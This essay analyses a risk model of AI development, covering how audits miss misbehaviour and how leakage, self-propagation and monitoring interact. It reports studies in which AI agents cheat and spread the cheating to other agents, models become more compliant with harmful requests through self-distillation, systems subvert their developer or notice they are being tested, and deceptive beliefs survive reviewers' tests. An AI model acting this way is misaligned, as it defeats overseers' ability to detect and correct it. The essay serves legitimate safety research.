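If auditors keep re-examining older models with better methods, the results could reveal how much early audits missed. Suppose the first audit of a model flags 2 percent of its tasks. Better audits of the same model later flag 3 percent, then 3.8, then 4, and further improvements find nothing new. The true rate was probably about 4 percent, so the first audit found about half of the tasks it should have flagged. Developers would learn this late, but could use it to estimate what audits of current models are missing.

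EleutherAI found some support for the first part of this prediction. Anthropic's recent reports include scores from Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another. Models that appeared in several reports tended to score worse on newer versions of the tool. The scores haven't levelled off yet, so they can't be used to determine the true rate.

Another possible explanation is that the newer tests are harder. The tool and the AI judges that score the results both changed between reports. Anthropic's separate audit has changed in similar ways. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic added 23 scenarios because they offered especially good opportunities to subvert the company. An older model might misbehave more in such scenarios even if the earlier audit had caught everything it did.

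Improving a test doesn't always make it find more problems, either. Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, which typically cut the rate at which Claude models recognized a test by almost half, but most of the models misbehaved at rates broadly similar to before. The rising scores only modestly support the risk model, since almost anyone would expect harder tests to find more problems.

A cleaner experiment would give new judges the transcripts from old tests, so that only the quality of detection changed. Developers can do this only if they keep the old models, the audits and a representative sample of the models' work. Keeping these would also help to show which misbehavior influenced later models.

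### Rates that change and affect each other

Keeping leakage constant is a strong assumption. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, tested a method in which an AI model teaches its successor. The teacher gets extra text, and the student, which does not see that text, learns to answer as the teacher does. The student then becomes the next teacher.

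Researchers started with two small public models that gave safe answers to 20 harmful requests, and trained them on those requests with harmless extra text such as "I like Owls" or "Excellent". On a separate test of 440 harmful requests, one version of the method using "Excellent" raised the share the models complied with from 26 to 94 percent in one model and from 31 to 97 percent in the other. The models' performance on mathematics stayed intact, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the change. Adding the instruction "Do not help with my request" instead did not have this effect.

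The figures come from the point in training where the models scored worst. Randomly chosen harmless requests didn't cause the problem, and complying with harmful requests isn't the same as resisting oversight. But the experiment shows that small errors can build up over generations even when nobody intends harm. Leakage is also hard to separate from self-propagation here, because the first change came from a safe model and so looks like leakage, while later changes came from models that were already less safe.

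Self-propagation can also vary with how work passes between agents. In Vaid's experiments, the tendency to carry cheating over to a new problem largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In that case 39 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent when there was no earlier cheating. Warnings also limited how far one agent's cheating spread, from 61 of 80 agents when nobody objected to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Better monitoring might therefore reduce self-propagation as well as catch more of its results, but a model with separate, constant rates would include only the improvement in detection.

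Poor oversight can also make later oversight harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people who supervise AI agents may start approving work without examining it. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success, they may train agents to produce confident summaries that people can skim.

Even the human side of oversight is more than one quantity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) separates how much oversight people could provide, how much they actually provide, and how much the AI requires. A company could hire more reviewers and still provide less oversight than its agents require if their work became harder to understand.

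An average rate can also hide changes within a group. Suppose half of uncooperative labor reproduces at a rate of 0.5 and half at 1.5, so the average is 1. After one generation, the faster-reproducing labor makes up three quarters of the total and the average is 1.25. After two, the average is 1.4, although neither rate has changed. EleutherAI suggests dividing labor into more groups for this reason, but each group would need its own estimates.

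*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) found a similar process in a different model, in which reviewers' tests influence which AI systems leave successors. Small random changes between generations helped deceptive beliefs spread, partly because systems could inherit these beliefs along with others that did well on the tests.

Fluctuating rates also produce worse outcomes than steady ones. When EleutherAI's researchers let leakage and self-propagation vary moderately over time, the proportion of runs that ended well fell from 35 percent to between 25 and 29 percent, and with larger variations it fell to between 20 and 27 percent. A bad period can lead to a loss that people never reverse, while a good one adds little lasting safety.

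Some of the model's other simplifications make it too pessimistic. For example, it assumes that developers never spend more on safety in response to misbehavior, however much they see. Others make it too optimistic, such as the assumption that fixes never damage cooperative work by mistake. The model also leaves out sources of uncooperative AI beyond the leading laboratories, including criminals.

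*systems dynamics model for pausing ai*, which describes a simulation of AI development and international governance, says that modelling such a complicated subject means combining many uncertain and controversial claims, which makes the result "somewhat arbitrary". This criticism applies to any simulation of this kind, and it is a good reason not to rely on the 25 percent figure. It weakens the comparisons between interventions less, though they also depend on the rates chosen. Estimating a single probability of losing control does not avoid the problem, because the estimator still has to make assumptions about monitoring and repair, without writing them down.

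### Whether one number could replace the rates

In the simplified steady state, one number is enough. Dividing the uncooperative share by the cooperative share gives:

u ÷ (1 − u) = k × (1 − O) ÷ O

Two developers with the same value on the right end up with the same uncooperative share, even if their leakage and fixing differ. A modeller who wanted only that share could use this value as a controllability score.

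The table compares two imaginary developers with the same score. It uses the simplified version, except in the last row, which changes self-propagation. The times are based on AI labor doubling every five months, as in the central estimate.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 5% | 2.1% |
| Share of misbehavior found and fixed | 50% | 30% |
| Long-run uncooperative share | 4.8% | 4.8% |
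| Time for half of a sudden increase to disappear | 5 months | 9 months |
| Long-run uncooperative share if self-propagation rises by 50% | 8% | 21% |

Developers A and B have the same score, but B makes fewer mistakes and is worse at correcting them. While conditions stay the same, this difference doesn't affect the long-run share of uncooperative work. If a bad training run suddenly adds uncooperative work, B takes almost twice as long as A to recover. If uncooperative AI gets better at spreading, B's share rises past the 10 percent line while A's stays below it. B is therefore more dangerous than A, but you couldn't tell from the score until conditions changed.

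One number can therefore summarize the present state of control, or compare similar developers over a period when their rates are steady. It would mislead someone trying to predict how well control will work as AI improves, because the rates would probably change by different amounts. It would also be a poor guide to spending, since a developer with high leakage and one with weak monitoring could have the same score but need different remedies.

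The separate rates may still be inaccurate. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that safety is a property of a whole system. EleutherAI's equations describe only the part that builds new AI. They don't show whether an uncooperative share of 25 percent would lead to a catastrophe, or whether a dictator might misuse AI that cooperates perfectly. A modeller would need separate estimates for both before using the equations' result to calculate existential risk.
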